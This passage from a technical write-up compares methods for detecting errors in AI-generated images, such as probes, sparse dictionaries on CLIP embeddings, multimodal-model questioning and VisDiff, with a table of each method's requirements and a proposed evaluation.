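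Nearly all these results come from language models or artificial data, and FailSAE, the one image study here, suggests the opposite. A plain probe would probably do at least as well as the dictionary on physical errors. This would be easy to test by training the same simple classifier on each of four inputs, namely the 768 numbers of the CLIP embedding, the classifier's 256 hidden numbers, the 2,048 transcoder features, and 2,048 random features of the embedding. The fairest score is balanced accuracy on new generated pictures. If the random features do as well as the transcoder's, any advantage over the embedding comes from having more features.

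For error types that people already know, a probe also solves the naming problem. GenBlemish-27K has about 12,900 marked hand errors, enough to train a probe for malformed hands. The probe's name would come from the labels rather than from a multimodal model's guess. The probe could still learn to detect people holding things instead, so it would need testing on pictures of normal hands in the same poses. Unlike a probe, the dictionary can discover error types that nobody has labelled.

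### What each method needs

None of these methods needs access to the inside of the generator. Some need the activations of another network, such as CLIP or DINOv2.

| Method | Annotations | Network activations | Comparison images | Failures it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility pipeline | "error" or "plausible" for each picture | CLIP and the classifier | photographs, as plausible examples | frequent errors that CLIP encodes |
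| Direct questions | only to check the answers | none | none | errors visible in one picture, including rare ones |
| Conceptual blindspots | none | DINOv2 | captioned real images | things a generator omits or exaggerates |
| VisDiff | a way to sort pictures into two sets | CLIP, for ranking | the second set | differences that captions mention |
| CompCon | none | none | pictures from a second generator | habits and biases that depend on the prompt |
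| FailSAE and SAEfarer | whether the classifier was right | the classifier being studied | none | a classifier's own mistakes |
| Plain probes | labels for each error type | an image encoder | none | known error types |

To detect malformed hands, a developer should probably start with a current multimodal model or a probe, because both are simpler than the pipeline and the error type is already known. The pipeline's value depends on whether it finds errors that the simpler methods miss. To test that, one could have annotators write down every error they see in 1,000 pictures from a new generator, then count how many of the error types each method finds and names correctly. Floating cups and impossible reflections would be more informative than hands, because every method's designers already knew to look for extra fingers.
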